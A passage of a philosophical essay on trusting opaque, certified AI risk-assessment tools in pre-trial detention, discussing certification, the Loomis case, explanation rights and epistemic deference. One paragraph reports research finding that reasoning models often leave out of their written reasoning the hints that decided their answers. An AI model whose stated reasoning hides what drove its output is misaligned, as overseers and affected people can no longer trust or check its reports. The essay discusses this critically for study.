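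Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making*, give certification a larger role. They identify four benefits of explanations: experts understand their tools, developers can find and correct errors, patients can give informed consent, and the public can debate how the systems work. They argue that most of this can happen when a body certifies the system, and doesn't have to be repeated for every patient.

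They model certification on drug approval. Drugs such as aspirin and lithium are judged by their effect on patients, who get a leaflet listing the side effects. Similarly, a certifier could examine an AI system thoroughly and state plainly how precise and reliable it is. A leaflet for the officer's tool might give the proportion of defendants at each risk level who missed court, and name the groups on which the certifier had too little data.

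Kempt and colleagues also reply to the complaint that people demand more of machines than of doctors. They accept a higher standard for the machine and want the certifier to enforce it before the machine reaches the clinic. Doctors often use rules of thumb, and nobody expects them to reconstruct every step of their thinking, but they choose those rules and can answer for the choice. A doctor whose hospital runs every scan through an AI system may have no practical way to opt out.

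They think that doctors and patients need not only a certificate but also outputs they can interpret and use in making a decision. This view of medicine shouldn't be extended to the courts too quickly. Unlike a patient, who can refuse a treatment if he dislikes what the leaflet says, a defendant can't refuse the score, and certification doesn't help him dispute an input he doesn't know about.

### From the certificate to the defendant

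The officer's reasoning from the certificate to the rating has several steps, and different evidence would defeat each of them.

1. *When this body certifies a tool as accurate and unbiased, the tool usually meets the body's standard.* The officer loses this reason on learning, for example, that the body passes nearly every vendor that pays it, or that vendors often withhold the construction model.
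2. *The body certified this version of the tool for this use.* This fails if the vendor has updated the tool in a way that matters, if the certificate has expired, or if it covers only sentencing.
3. *When a tool meets the standard, most of its outputs of this kind are right.* A standard that sets only an overall accuracy doesn't guarantee this. The face classifier in the earlier example was right about most of the town but wrong about most of the people it flagged. The tests may also have been too easy. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease was about 90% accurate on clear, well-lit images, but in real clinics many images were blurred or off-centre, and it often couldn't read them.
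4. *The officer understands what the output means.* If "high risk" means that three in ten such defendants miss court, the rating can be correct although most of them will turn up. An officer who reads it as "he will miss court" is drawing a conclusion that nobody certified.
5. *Nothing about this case makes the rating less likely to be right than usual.* If a clerk has entered another man's arrests in the defendant's record, the rating is worthless. The job offer may also count against it, if the tool didn't take the offer into account.
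6. *So the rating is probably right.*

Doubts about the premises add up. If the officer is 95% confident in each of the five, and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all five are true is about 77%. The rating could still be right if one of them is false, but the argument for it is weaker than the officer's confidence in any single premise suggests. The first premise also needs care, because how much a certificate should raise the officer's confidence depends on how often bad tools pass as well as how often good ones do.

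An officer who relies on a certifier can still read the certificate's scope and date, ask what "high risk" means, and check the defendant's record for mistakes. The officer has to rely largely on trust only for the quality of the certifier's tests and standards.

*The epistemic cost of opacity* objects that a doctor with good evidence that an opaque system is reliable still doesn't *know* that its output is true. It argues that, from the doctor's point of view, the belief could easily have been false, so the doctor is lucky when it is true, and knowledge is incompatible with luck. Even if this is correct, the doctor's belief may still be reasonable. Someone with one ticket in a large lottery can reasonably believe that it will lose, although many philosophers deny that they know it. The officer can be in the same position. The objection matters more if jailing a person requires knowledge,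 and some philosophers of law hold that courts should not punish people on statistical evidence alone, however strong.

### Who certifies the certifier?

If the officer needs a reason to trust the tool, and the certifier provides that reason, the officer seems to need a reason to trust the certifier too. An accreditation body can provide one, but then the officer needs a reason to trust that body. The chain must go on forever, return to where it started, or end with someone whom nobody has checked.

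The same regress arises outside AI. Koskinen observes that scientists have to trust the peer reviewers and others who "police" their communities. If the regress made all such trust unreasonable, nobody could reasonably believe a physics textbook. So something must be wrong with the demand that every authority be approved by another, but this doesn't show that the officer's own chain of authorities is a good one.

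Accreditation is partly circular because accreditation bodies evaluate one another. These evaluations can still be useful, since a body that approves incompetent certifiers damages the reputation of the others and so gives them a motive to object. But the bodies may share blind spots, or prefer not to criticise colleagues who will soon evaluate them. Goldman's warning about agreement applies here too. An accreditor provides a much stronger check by repeating some of the certifier's tests than by only confirming that the paperwork is in order.

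A better answer is that the chain can end in results that anyone can see. People can tell that a lift inspector is bad at the job when the lifts break down, even if they don't know how inspection works. With pre-trial tools, the court notices when someone rated low risk fails to appear, but not when someone is jailed by mistake. A certifier that wants to protect its reputation therefore has more reason to worry about tools that are too lenient than too harsh, but defendants need protection from the harsh ones.

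Critics can make up for some of this. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* argues that many people should pass information from experts to everyone else, and that they should contest one another's claims. For risk tools, this would mean that rival certifiers, university researchers and defence lawyers could all test the same product. The officer wouldn't have to follow their disputes in detail, and would need only good reason to think that one of them would probably have found and reported any serious mistake by the certifier. The officer has no such reason when the vendor allows only one certifier to examine the tool.

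### Whether anyone can take responsibility for an opaque system

Koskinen doubts that trust in people can support belief in a system that nobody understands. She starts from what she calls the *necessary trust view*, which holds that scientists depend on work they can't check, so they have to trust colleagues who can take responsibility for it. The view also covers instruments, as long as somebody understands them. When people cross a bridge, they are trusting the engineers and builders. But if a neural network is essentially opaque, even its developers can't fully grasp how it works, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for it, and scientists who use it are relying on it blindly.

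One of her examples is a small printed patch that looks to people like a jumble of colours. When researchers photographed scenes containing the patch, image classifiers labelled the picture a toaster, almost regardless of what else was in it. It isn't entirely clear why this works. A classifier may also have learned to make choices that involve values, such as how to treat borderline cases, without anyone having decided on them. The officer's certifier could be like an engineer who has driven many lorries over a bridge but doesn't know what holds it up.

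Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that "taking responsibility" for a system can mean either fully understanding how it works internally or being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Peters thinks that Koskinen requires full understanding and that this is too much to ask. Parents are commonly liable for damage their three-year-old causes, although they don't fully understand why the child acts as he does. Scientists don't fully understand their own minds either, so on Koskinen's standard they couldn't take responsibility even for their own conclusions. Scientists deal with this opacity through external checks, and Peters suggests that developers and independent auditing bodies could apply similar checks to opaque systems.

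The example of the child is weaker than that of the scientist. A parent who pays for a broken window has accepted liability, but this gives the neighbours no reason to believe the parent's predictions about what the child will do next. Koskinen drew a similar distinction in a 2024 response, arguing that developers can be morally and legally responsible for a system without being able to take *informed epistemic* responsibility for it. That would require someone who can explain, on request, the basis and criteria of the system's classifications.

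Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, answers that people don't meet this standard either. A radiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan can point to the protein deposits in it, describe her training and cite her record of accurate diagnoses, but she can't guarantee that nothing else influenced her. Software that explains AI outputs can offer roughly the same kinds of support, and developers can test the explanations, for instance by hiding the features that supposedly mattered and checking whether the system does worse. Peters requires that the system be accurate, validated by the relevant experts, designed with scientists' help, and monitored and controlled, and that its explanations be sufficiently faithful to what it does. Peters also treats trust as a matter of degree, so some uncertainty about a system lowers trust in its developers without destroying it.

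Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, argues that scientists can rely on AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, without anyone understanding the whole network. On this view, they need compelling evidence that it is reliable for the task at hand, and researchers they can trust to have produced that evidence properly. A certifier plays a similar role to those researchers. In 2020, AlphaFold2 easily won CASP, a competition whose organisers ask for the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Someone who trusts the organisers has a good reason to believe that AlphaFold2 works, regardless of how well its developers understand it.

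Ortmann's answer seems correct when the question is whether an output is probably right. The certifier can take informed responsibility for its tests, and the officer's inference depends only on those tests. But AlphaFold2 is an unusually favourable case, because laboratories can measure a protein's shape and compare it with the prediction, while nobody can measure what a jailed defendant would have done. Koskinen's argument also remains strong where outputs contain value judgements. A certifier can report how many people a tool wrongly rates as high risk, but if the tool has learned to treat one kind of defendant more harshly than another, test results can't make anyone answerable for that difference. Someone has to look for such patterns and decide whether they are acceptable.

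### People with reason to distrust the institution

Schmidt and Blatt's claim that users can usually trust certifiers will be less convincing to people whom institutions have served badly. Suppose the defendant comes from a neighbourhood where the police stopped people for years without good cause, and official reviews repeatedly found nothing wrong. If he doubts the certificate because institutions have wrongly vouched for fairness before, he is relying on a track record, which is the kind of evidence Goldman recommended.

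Theunissen and Browning discuss a medical device that failed in this way. A pulse oximeter shines light through a patient's finger to estimate the oxygen in the blood. Researchers had tested the technology in a mainly white community, and a study published in 2020 found that it often overestimated the oxygen levels of people with darker skin. Hospitals were using these readings at the time to decide which Covid-19 patients were at high risk, and some patients with darker skin were in more danger than their readings suggested. A patient with darker skin who had doubted the device would have been right, even if it was accurate for most people.

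De Proost and Pozzi (2024), in *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, discuss institutions that don't deserve trust and how they might be repaired. Their paper usefully corrects accounts that treat distrust mainly as something to overcome with better communication, because persuading people to trust an untrustworthy institution leaves them worse off.

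The officer and the defendant may start with different evidence, so it can be reasonable for one to believe the certificate and for the other to doubt it. But once the officer knows that official bodies wrongly approved similar practices, that history is evidence for the officer too, even though it happened to other people. It weakens the premise that the certifier is usually right, and weakens it more if the certifier resembles those bodies. Their record should count less against a new organisation with different funding and methods.

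It may be hard to tell whether a certifier is different. Cardiff University's *Opacity and trust in institutions* describes how people dealing with large institutions, such as health services and legal systems, often can't see how a decision was made or who really made it. A certifier that doesn't publish its methods is opaque in this sense, so the defendant can see neither how the tool reached its result nor how the certifier assessed the tool.

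Theunissen and Browning want institutional explanations to include what the designers did to make a system fit for communities with a history of neglect and abuse. If the designers did nothing, perhaps because they had too few cases, the explanation should contain a warning to be more sceptical of the system's outputs for those patients. The same rule would suit the officer's certificate. If the certifier tested the tool on very few people from the defendant's neighbourhood, the certificate gives the officer little reason to believe the defendant's rating, however honest the certifier is.

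## The view that hidden reasons make deference unreasonable

Even if the certifier is honest and competent, the officer doesn't know why the tool rated this defendant "high risk". Critics of opaque systems give three arguments for why this matters. One is that overseers who can't see a system's reasons can't spot the cases it gets wrong. Another is that the state owes the defendant reasons he can dispute. The last is that an officer who can't give reasons for jailing someone can't answer for the decision.

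### Catching the tool's mistakes

Suppose the certificate shows that nine in ten of the tool's ratings are right. The officer then knows that about one in ten is wrong, but can't tell which from a screen that shows only "high risk". If the screen also showed that a rating depended on twelve arrests, an officer who had read the file would see that this defendant has only two, and that someone had probably entered the wrong record.

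Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, argues that judging AI systems by the good they do often favours explanations. He shares this standard with opponents such as the philosopher Alex London, who hold that accuracy matters more than explanation because accurate systems do more good. People are affected by the final decision, which a person usually makes after seeing the system's output. An accurate tool improves that decision only if the person follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, and experiments suggest that people are bad at this. A good explanation would make the output easier to check.

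Explanations can also help people to correct a system. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. The cause was easy to guess, but many errors have less obvious causes, and developers who don't know the cause of an error can't easily tell whether they have fixed it. People who appeal against decisions find mistakes too, but they need to know the reasoning, because people who agree on the facts can still disagree about what follows from them.

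Buijsman acknowledges that the explanations current software produces have mostly done little to improve people's decisions, although explanations designed for a particular task had better results in a few studies. He blames the explanations, because people who saw them didn't understand the systems any better either. That is plausible, but it means the argument partly depends on explanations that nobody can yet provide for complex systems. He also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better final decisions despite these problems, outcomes give no reason to reject it.

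### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should stop trying to explain black boxes and instead use *interpretable* models, which are simple enough to follow. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, quotes her main objection to explanation software, which is that an explanation that matched the original model completely would make the original unnecessary, and any other explanation will be wrong about some cases.

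Peters imagines a black box that predicts reoffending partly from ethnicity, which is correlated with age in the records. An explanation program might report that the black box used age. This explanation would predict many of the ratings correctly, but it would hide the use of ethnicity, which is what the officer most needed to know about.

Rudin also denies that accuracy requires opacity. One of her examples is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that it was about as accurate as COMPAS. The rules are open to objection, since they predict an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record. But anyone can see this and argue about it, whereas a similar rule inside COMPAS could go unnoticed for years.

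Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) share Rudin's preference for simple models in critical decisions, but they point out in *Justifiability and AI* that such models are hard to build for images, text and other data with very many variables. The officer's tool uses a criminal record and some interview answers, which suit a simple model. Rudin's argument is therefore a strong reason for the county not to buy an opaque tool. It is a weaker reason for an officer who already has one to ignore its ratings, which may still be better than no ratings.

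### The secret score in *State v. Loomis*

The best-known legal test of secret scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis was the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. According to the ruling, the sentencing judge received a pre-sentence report with a COMPAS assessment attached, which rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales, for pre-trial, general and violent reoffending.

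The report warned that the scores were not intended to decide whether someone goes to prison, or for how long. But the judge cited the assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when ruling out probation. Loomis's two sentences totaled six years in prison and five years under supervision.

Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process in three ways. He had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but couldn't check the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret. He had a right to an individualized sentence, but COMPAS works by comparing people with groups. And COMPAS took his gender into account, though the two sides couldn't agree on how because the formula was secret. Loomis said it treated gender as a risk factor, while the state said it compared men only with men and women only with women.

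Loomis's argument about secrecy relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a death sentence that rested partly on information the defendant had no chance to deny or explain. The Wisconsin court found the comparison imperfect. Loomis and the judge had seen the same assessment, which listed 21 questions and answers, including the number of times Loomis had been arrested (twelve). He could check these answers and argue that other facts showed the score was wrong.

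This is a reasonable answer about the inputs, but it doesn't cover what COMPAS did with them. If Loomis had really been arrested eleven times, he could have said so, but he couldn't have found out whether the correction mattered or argued that COMPAS gave arrests too much weight. David Thompson, an expert witness for the defence, testified that the judge didn't even know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

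All seven justices upheld the sentence, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). Judges may consider a COMPAS score, but they may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. It also can't be the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can safely be supervised in the community, and judges must explain other factors that independently support the sentence. The court required pre-sentence reports that contain a score to include these limits and five warnings:

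- The vendor has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
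- The developer designed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The court expected the warnings to help judges decide how much weight to give a score. They can only help a little, because they are the same for every defendant. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders still can't tell whether it overstated this defendant's risk, or by how much. In *Algorithmic Injustice*, Freeman (2016) argued that the court had failed to protect defendants' due process rights. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

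The rule that a score can't be determinative is also hard to apply. The trial judge later said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and that the score only corroborated other findings. There is little point in having the score if the other factors are always enough, but if it tips a close case, a secret calculation has made the difference between probation and prison. Using the score only as corroboration doesn't avoid this problem, because a judge who would have ignored a low score isn't justified in feeling more confident after a high one.

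### Reasons a defendant can dispute

Loomis's complaint was partly about accuracy, but several philosophers discussed by Buijsman think defendants are entitled to reasons even when the score is correct. Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on *informed self-advocacy*, people's ability to pursue their interests within a system of rules and to challenge mistakes. If a defendant knows that a steady job lowers his score, he can look for one before the hearing, and he can complain afterwards if the tool didn't count it. Seth Lazar argues that those who use AI to exercise power over others must explain themselves, because otherwise their power isn't democratically legitimate. Similarly, a court that convicted a guilty man without letting him speak would have wronged him, even though it reached the right verdict.

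Article 86 of the EU's AI Act now gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision affecting them on the output of a high-risk AI system. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If the person asks, the organisation must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide, points out that this applies even if a human was involved in the decision.

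Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, and isn't among the exceptions listed in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The EU postponed some other parts of the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The right in Article 86 will probably have little practical effect before 2 December 2027, however, because it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk for being on its list of sensitive uses. The rules for those systems apply from that date, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

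The right also requires less disclosure than Loomis wanted. An organisation might satisfy it by saying that the rating counted heavily and that the defendant's old arrests counted too, without revealing how the tool calculated the rating. The defendant would still have something specific to dispute.

### Answering for the decision

Suppose the defense lawyer asks the officer why the defendant is in jail. The officer could reply that the tool rated him high risk and that an independent body had certified the tool. This explains why the officer believed the rating, but not what about the defendant justifies jailing him or why this level of risk is high enough. Wisconsin law requires more of judges. The state's Supreme Court, quoting an earlier case, said they misuse their discretion if they impose a sentence "without the underpinnings of an explained judicial reasoning process".

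One objection to this view is that people often follow guidance they couldn't explain. Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, calls this a *division of deliberative labour*. A court, for example, may accept another court's conclusion without examining the reasoning. A child who stays away from a hot stove because her parents told her to is just as safe as one who understands burns. Ferreira concludes that guidance can be appropriate even if nobody can scrutinise it, and that we should judge it by its results.

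Ferreira assumes that the guidance works, which is one of the things the officer needs to find out. The child also obeys for her own good, whereas the defendant would bear the consequences of the officer following the tool. And her parents could tell her why the stove is dangerous if she asked, but nobody may be able to tell the officer why the tool rated this defendant as it did.

### Whether human reasons are any clearer

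Defenders of opaque systems reply that people's reasons are hidden too. An officer may sincerely say that he jailed a man because of the man's past arrests, when the real cause was the man's rudeness. The philosophers John Zerilli and Cameron Buckner have argued along these lines that demanding more transparency from machines than from people is a double standard.

Peters describes an experiment that Buckner cites. Researchers showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. The researchers then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch, and they sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

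Peters replies that giving a reason affects what people do next. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience will face criticism if her next decisions don't fit that reason, so she tends to act on it, even if it wasn't what moved her the first time. In follow-up experiments, people who chose again between the same photographs kept picking the one they had mistakenly defended. In a similar study of policy opinions, the changed opinions lasted at least a week, especially among people who had given reasons for them. A separate explanation program doesn't influence the system it describes in this way, so if it gives the wrong reason for a rating, it will keep doing so until a programmer notices.

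This is a real difference, but it helps later defendants more than the present one. In the experiments, people acted on reasons they had made up, but those reasons were still false accounts of their original decisions. The present defendant can at least use the stated reason to challenge the decision. If the officer says the defendant is in jail because he has no job, the defendant's lawyer can look for unemployed defendants whom the same officer released. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, and knew of no study that had directly compared how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions.

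It might also be justified to demand more transparency from AI systems than from officers, because a county can often choose a tool whose reasons anyone can read but can't redesign its officers' minds.

### Explanations that don't match the causes

Demanding an explanation is of little use if the explanation is false. Babic and colleagues make this objection to LIME, a popular program for explaining black boxes. Suppose a bank's system refuses Steve a loan. LIME makes small changes to his details, records how the system's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum that gives roughly the same answers for cases close to his. It then reports the weights as the explanation, so Steve might learn that he would have got the loan with a somewhat higher income.

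The bank's system never calculated that weighted sum. If another applicant, Stacey, asks for an explanation, LIME will fit a different sum for her, because the system is nonlinear and each sum approximates it only near one applicant. Babic and colleagues therefore call such explanations rationalisations, and warn that people lose even more trust in a system when they discover its explanations were unfaithful.

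Language models raise a similar problem when they write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Much newer models have replaced both, but the experiment showed that fluent reasoning can leave out what decided the answer.

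Peters's contrast between people and machines is less sharp for these models, since the reasoning a model writes before its answer can influence that answer. But the written reasoning may leave out other things that influenced the answer. If the officer's tool wrote a sensible paragraph about each defendant, the officer might trust it more than a bare score without having better grounds to. A certifier could test for omissions by changing one detail, such as the defendant's neighbourhood, and checking whether the rating changes while the written reasons don't mention that detail.

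### Justifying decisions without explaining outputs

Babic and colleagues conclude that people should stop looking for the causes of each output and ask for a justification. They distinguish *motivating* reasons, which lead someone to act, from *normative* reasons, which count in favour of the action. In one example, John gives blood because he suspects he has an infectious disease and knows that the blood service will test for it. This is his motivating reason, but he lacks a good normative reason, because he is putting other people at risk when he could have asked his doctor for a test.

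In their main example, an opaque system decides the order in which patients receive kidneys, and a patient called Tom asks why he is so low in the queue. The people in charge could defend his place by pointing to other patients' greater need or better chances of a successful transplant, without knowing how the system calculated it. Sometimes no defence will be convincing. It would be hard to justify putting fifty older white patients in poor health ahead of fifty healthy young black ones. Understanding a system also isn't enough to justify it. A queue that penalised patients for driving red sports cars would be unfair even if everyone understood it.

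On this view, a reliable system can deserve trust if people can justify how it distributes benefits and harms, even when nobody can explain its outputs. Babic and colleagues, like Theunissen and Browning, think this trust often depends on institutions, though they acknowledge that institutions can abuse it.

They compare justification to an appeal court, which reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion without investigating what really moved the judge. The comparison helps them less than it seems to, because an opaque system doesn't provide an opinion to review. Someone has to supply the reasons afterwards, and reasons that support the whole queue may not support Tom's place in it. If a typing error dropped him thirty places, the overall pattern would look almost the same.

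Buijsman proposes keeping opaque systems at some distance from the decisions people might want to dispute. One hospital system suggests which tests to run when a patient may have sepsis, and doctors then make the diagnosis from test results they understand. A health insurer lets software approve claims, while its staff examine the remaining claims without the software's help. Anyone whose claim is rejected can therefore get an explanation from the person who rejected it.

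The officer's county could copy the insurer by automatically releasing defendants with low ratings and having officers decide the other cases from the file alone. This would be harder in a court, because officers would know that every defendant they saw had failed to get a low rating, and they might treat that as evidence. A mistaken release can also lead to someone being injured, whereas a mistaken insurance payment only costs money.

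### Which of the arguments a certificate could answer

A certificate could largely answer the argument about undetected mistakes. Officers don't have to catch every error if they make better decisions with the tool than without it. A certifier could try to measure this by testing officers and the tool together, as Schmidt and Blatt's argument requires. Even with a good result, officers still couldn't tell which ratings are wrong, so an equally accurate tool with visible reasons would be preferable.

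No certificate would give the defendant reasons he could dispute, because it would be the same for every defendant and contain nothing about him. A certifier could refuse to pass any tool whose vendor kept the factors and weights secret. But then the disclosure would meet the defendant's demand, and the certificate would only confirm that the disclosure was accurate.

A certificate could help the officer justify relying on the tool and the county justify buying it, but it couldn't supply the reasons for jailing this man. The officer might find those in the file, as the Wisconsin court required judges to do, but this file contains two old arrests, perfect attendance at court and a job offer. If only the rating supports jail, the officer has no other reason to give the defendant's lawyer.

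The demands for contestable reasons and for an answerable officer concern what the officer may do, and Buijsman expressly declines to claim that *believing* an output requires an explanation. Only the argument about undetected mistakes applies directly to belief, and it doesn't show that belief is unreasonable when most of the ratings are right. Hidden reasons are therefore a stronger objection to jailing the defendant than to believing the rating.

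## Whether the output should replace the overseer's own judgement or be weighed with it

Suppose the officer may give the tool's rating some credence although its reasons are hidden. She has also read the file and thinks the defendant would come back to court. If the tool is the better judge, preemptionists think its rating should replace her own reasons, while defenders of the total evidence view think she should weigh both. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, lists this among the old questions about human experts that AI systems now raise in a new form.

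### The case for setting one's own reasons aside

The idea of preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued in the 1980s that a legitimate authority's instruction replaces the reasons a person would otherwise have acted on. Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief in 2012. On her account, another person is an authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I'm more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. Their belief then replaces my other reasons on the question, instead of being added to them.

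The main support for both theories is the *track-record argument*. Suppose the tool gives a yes or no answer to whether a defendant would miss court if released. It is right in 90% of cases and the officer in 80%, and their errors are independent, so neither is more likely to be wrong when the other is. A hundred cases would then divide like this:

| | Officer right | Officer wrong |
|---|---|---|
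| Tool right | 72 | 18 |
| Tool wrong | 8 | 2 |

The officer and the tool disagree in 26 cases. If she always follows the tool, she will be right in 90 of the hundred. Suppose she compromises by keeping her own answer in half of the disagreements, with no particular insight into where she is more likely to be right. She will be right in 4 of those 13 cases and wrong in 9, and her total will fall to 85. This is better than she would do alone but worse than always following the tool.

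The argument holds whether or not the tool's errors are independent of the officer's. If the tool gets ten more cases right than the officer overall, it must also get ten more right among the cases where they disagree.

Jennifer Lackey objects that a person could do even better by following the authority except when they know, or are sure, that it is wrong. Hexsel replies in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* that a layperson can rarely know this. Being sure isn't enough, because people are often sure of false things, and a layperson's certainty that an expert is wrong often comes from not knowing the field.

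Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend a more limited kind of preemption. As Hexsel describes it, an authority's opinion screens off a layperson's evidence only if the evidence belongs to the authority's field and the layperson has no reason to think the authority ignored it. She still has the evidence, but using it on this question would be irrational. They see this as a case of undercutting defeat, because she has reason to doubt her own weighing of the evidence when a better judge has already weighed it.

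They argue that if the layperson gives her own evidence any weight, her confidence will differ at least slightly from the authority's. Since she has reason to think the authority's confidence is more accurate, she would be choosing the one she has reason to think is less accurate.

It isn't clear that this covers the officer. Hexsel restricts the thesis to laypeople facing experts who have far more evidence and skill, and an officer who is right 80% of the time is hardly a layperson about defendants. The argument also depends on her having to choose between the tool's level of confidence and a less accurate one. If she and the tool tend to make different mistakes, combining their verdicts may be more accurate than relying on either alone.

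Critics also ask what preemptionists would do about an absurd instruction, such as a doctor who has always given good advice telling a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. Zagzebski answers that the patient can be more certain that this is bad advice than that the doctor is an authority, and may therefore stop treating the doctor as one. This is sensible, but it means the patient uses their own evidence after all, to judge the doctor. It also helps only in extreme cases. The officer could dismiss a tool that predicted a man in a coma would flee the country, but a "yes" for a man with two old arrests isn't absurd, even if she thinks it mistaken.

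### The case for weighing everything together

Lange counts Lackey, Katherine Dormandy and Christoph Jäger among the defenders of total evidence views. They argue, among other things, that an authority may have missed something a layperson knows. Jäger adds that a good authority helps people understand how their own considerations bear on the question, which they won't learn by copying the authority's conclusion.

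Lange thinks the standard objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI system. Users may assume that a system that does so well overall has already taken their own reasons into account, and so defer to it more completely than they would to a person. Lange also thinks AI systems lack the warning signs that human experts give, such as hesitating or contradicting themselves. This is true of a tool that prints only "high risk", but less true of language models, which can express doubt and contradict themselves. Lastly, a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with a bare output has no medical reasons left for her diagnosis. If she had deferred to a colleague, she could usually have worked out roughly what the colleague's reasons were.

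Lange therefore proposes that users defer to a system of proven reliability unless one of the four circumstances listed earlier gives them reason not to. The officer should reconsider if the certifier tested the tool only on adults and the defendant is 17, or if the tool keeps wrongly predicting that people without a fixed address will miss court. She should also reconsider if a second certified tool predicts that he will return, or if the job offer arrived after the tool had processed the case.

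The theories can give different answers when two tools disagree. Suppose the second tool is also right 90% of the time, the officer and both tools err independently, and half of such defendants would miss court. The tools' answers then cancel out. On the total evidence view, the officer should rely on her own verdict and be 80% confident that the defendant will return. A strict preemptionist who has set that verdict aside would be 50% confident.

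In other cases, Lange's procedure is closer to Constantin and Grundmann's position than the names suggest. Both would have the officer follow the tool in an ordinary case, and both would let her use evidence that the tool missed. They still differ over her general reading of the file. Lange defines the tool's output as a *contributory* reason, which the officer should combine with her own reasons, so her reading ought to count even when none of the four circumstances holds. But under the procedure she simply defers in that situation, and Lange doesn't specify how much her own reading should reduce her confidence.

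*Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) asks whether people can have positive duties towards those who know more than they do if expert opinion doesn't preempt, or replace, their own evidence. On the total evidence view, one such duty follows from the ordinary duty to respect evidence. An officer who gives a well-tested tool no weight ignores strong evidence, just as she would if she refused to open the file.

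Lange claims two further advantages for the view. Doctors and other experts will keep their skills because they have to look out for exceptions. Human overseers will also have a purpose besides accountability, since somebody must notice when the system has gone beyond its domain or missed something. These advantages depend on overseers being good at noticing such cases. If most of the exceptions they make are mistakes, there is a case for committing in advance to follow the system. Lange also accepts that few current systems meet the conditions for deference, though some narrow medical imaging tools come close.

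### How far the comparison with human experts goes

Both theories were made for human experts. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, argues that much of what justifies deferring to those experts could also justify deferring to an opaque AI system. Patients who can't follow a doctor's reasoning can still trust the doctor, because boards and licensing bodies check that doctors are competent. Ross thinks transparency is often a substitute for this kind of assurance, and that people who could verify a system's trustworthiness in another way might not need transparency.

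She takes conditions for deference from Hardwig, who held that a layperson may defer if she hasn't done the expert's reasoning, isn't able to do it, and can't assess the evidence herself. Adapted to AI, they become conditions on using an opaque system where people could be harmed:

- Neither humans nor transparent models have done the task on the scale at which the system will do it.
- Transparent models aren't practically capable of doing it.
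- Nobody can explain the system satisfactorily in the time available. This must be because they are unable to, and not because they are unwilling to spend the resources.

The officer's tool does badly on this test. Officers and judges made pre-trial decisions long before such tools existed, and simple models have predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS. If the vendor is keeping the formula secret, the tool also fails the last condition. Ross acknowledges that her framework rules out many of the most criticised uses of opaque AI. Her argument is much more favourable to systems that forecast extreme weather or threats to the world's food supply, where there may be far too much data for people or simple models.

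Koskinen would object that an AI application can't be held accountable for what it does, and so isn't a fit object of trust. Bell suggests getting round such objections by treating AI systems *as if* they were human testifiers to answer particular questions about them, much as scientists use analogies. He reads Ross's work as an example. The comparison can then be useful even if the system has no beliefs or intentions, as long as it resembles a human expert in the ways that matter to the question.

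The officer can discuss a forecast with a psychologist but not with a score, and this difference matters a great deal for her question. If a psychologist tells her that the defendant will probably miss court, she can ask, "Did you know about the job?" The psychologist might answer that it makes no difference, because the defendant has lost three jobs this year, or he might change the forecast.

### Deference as a rule about probabilities

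In 1988 the logician Haim Gaifman gave deference a precise form. A source is an *expert function* for someone if, on learning that the source gives a claim a certain probability, they would give it the same one:

P(q | the expert's probability for q is x) = x

Here q is the claim and P is the person's own probability. If a weather forecaster is 70% confident of rain, someone who treats the forecaster as an expert function will be 70% confident too, whatever their own earlier opinion was. This is preemption applied to degrees of confidence.

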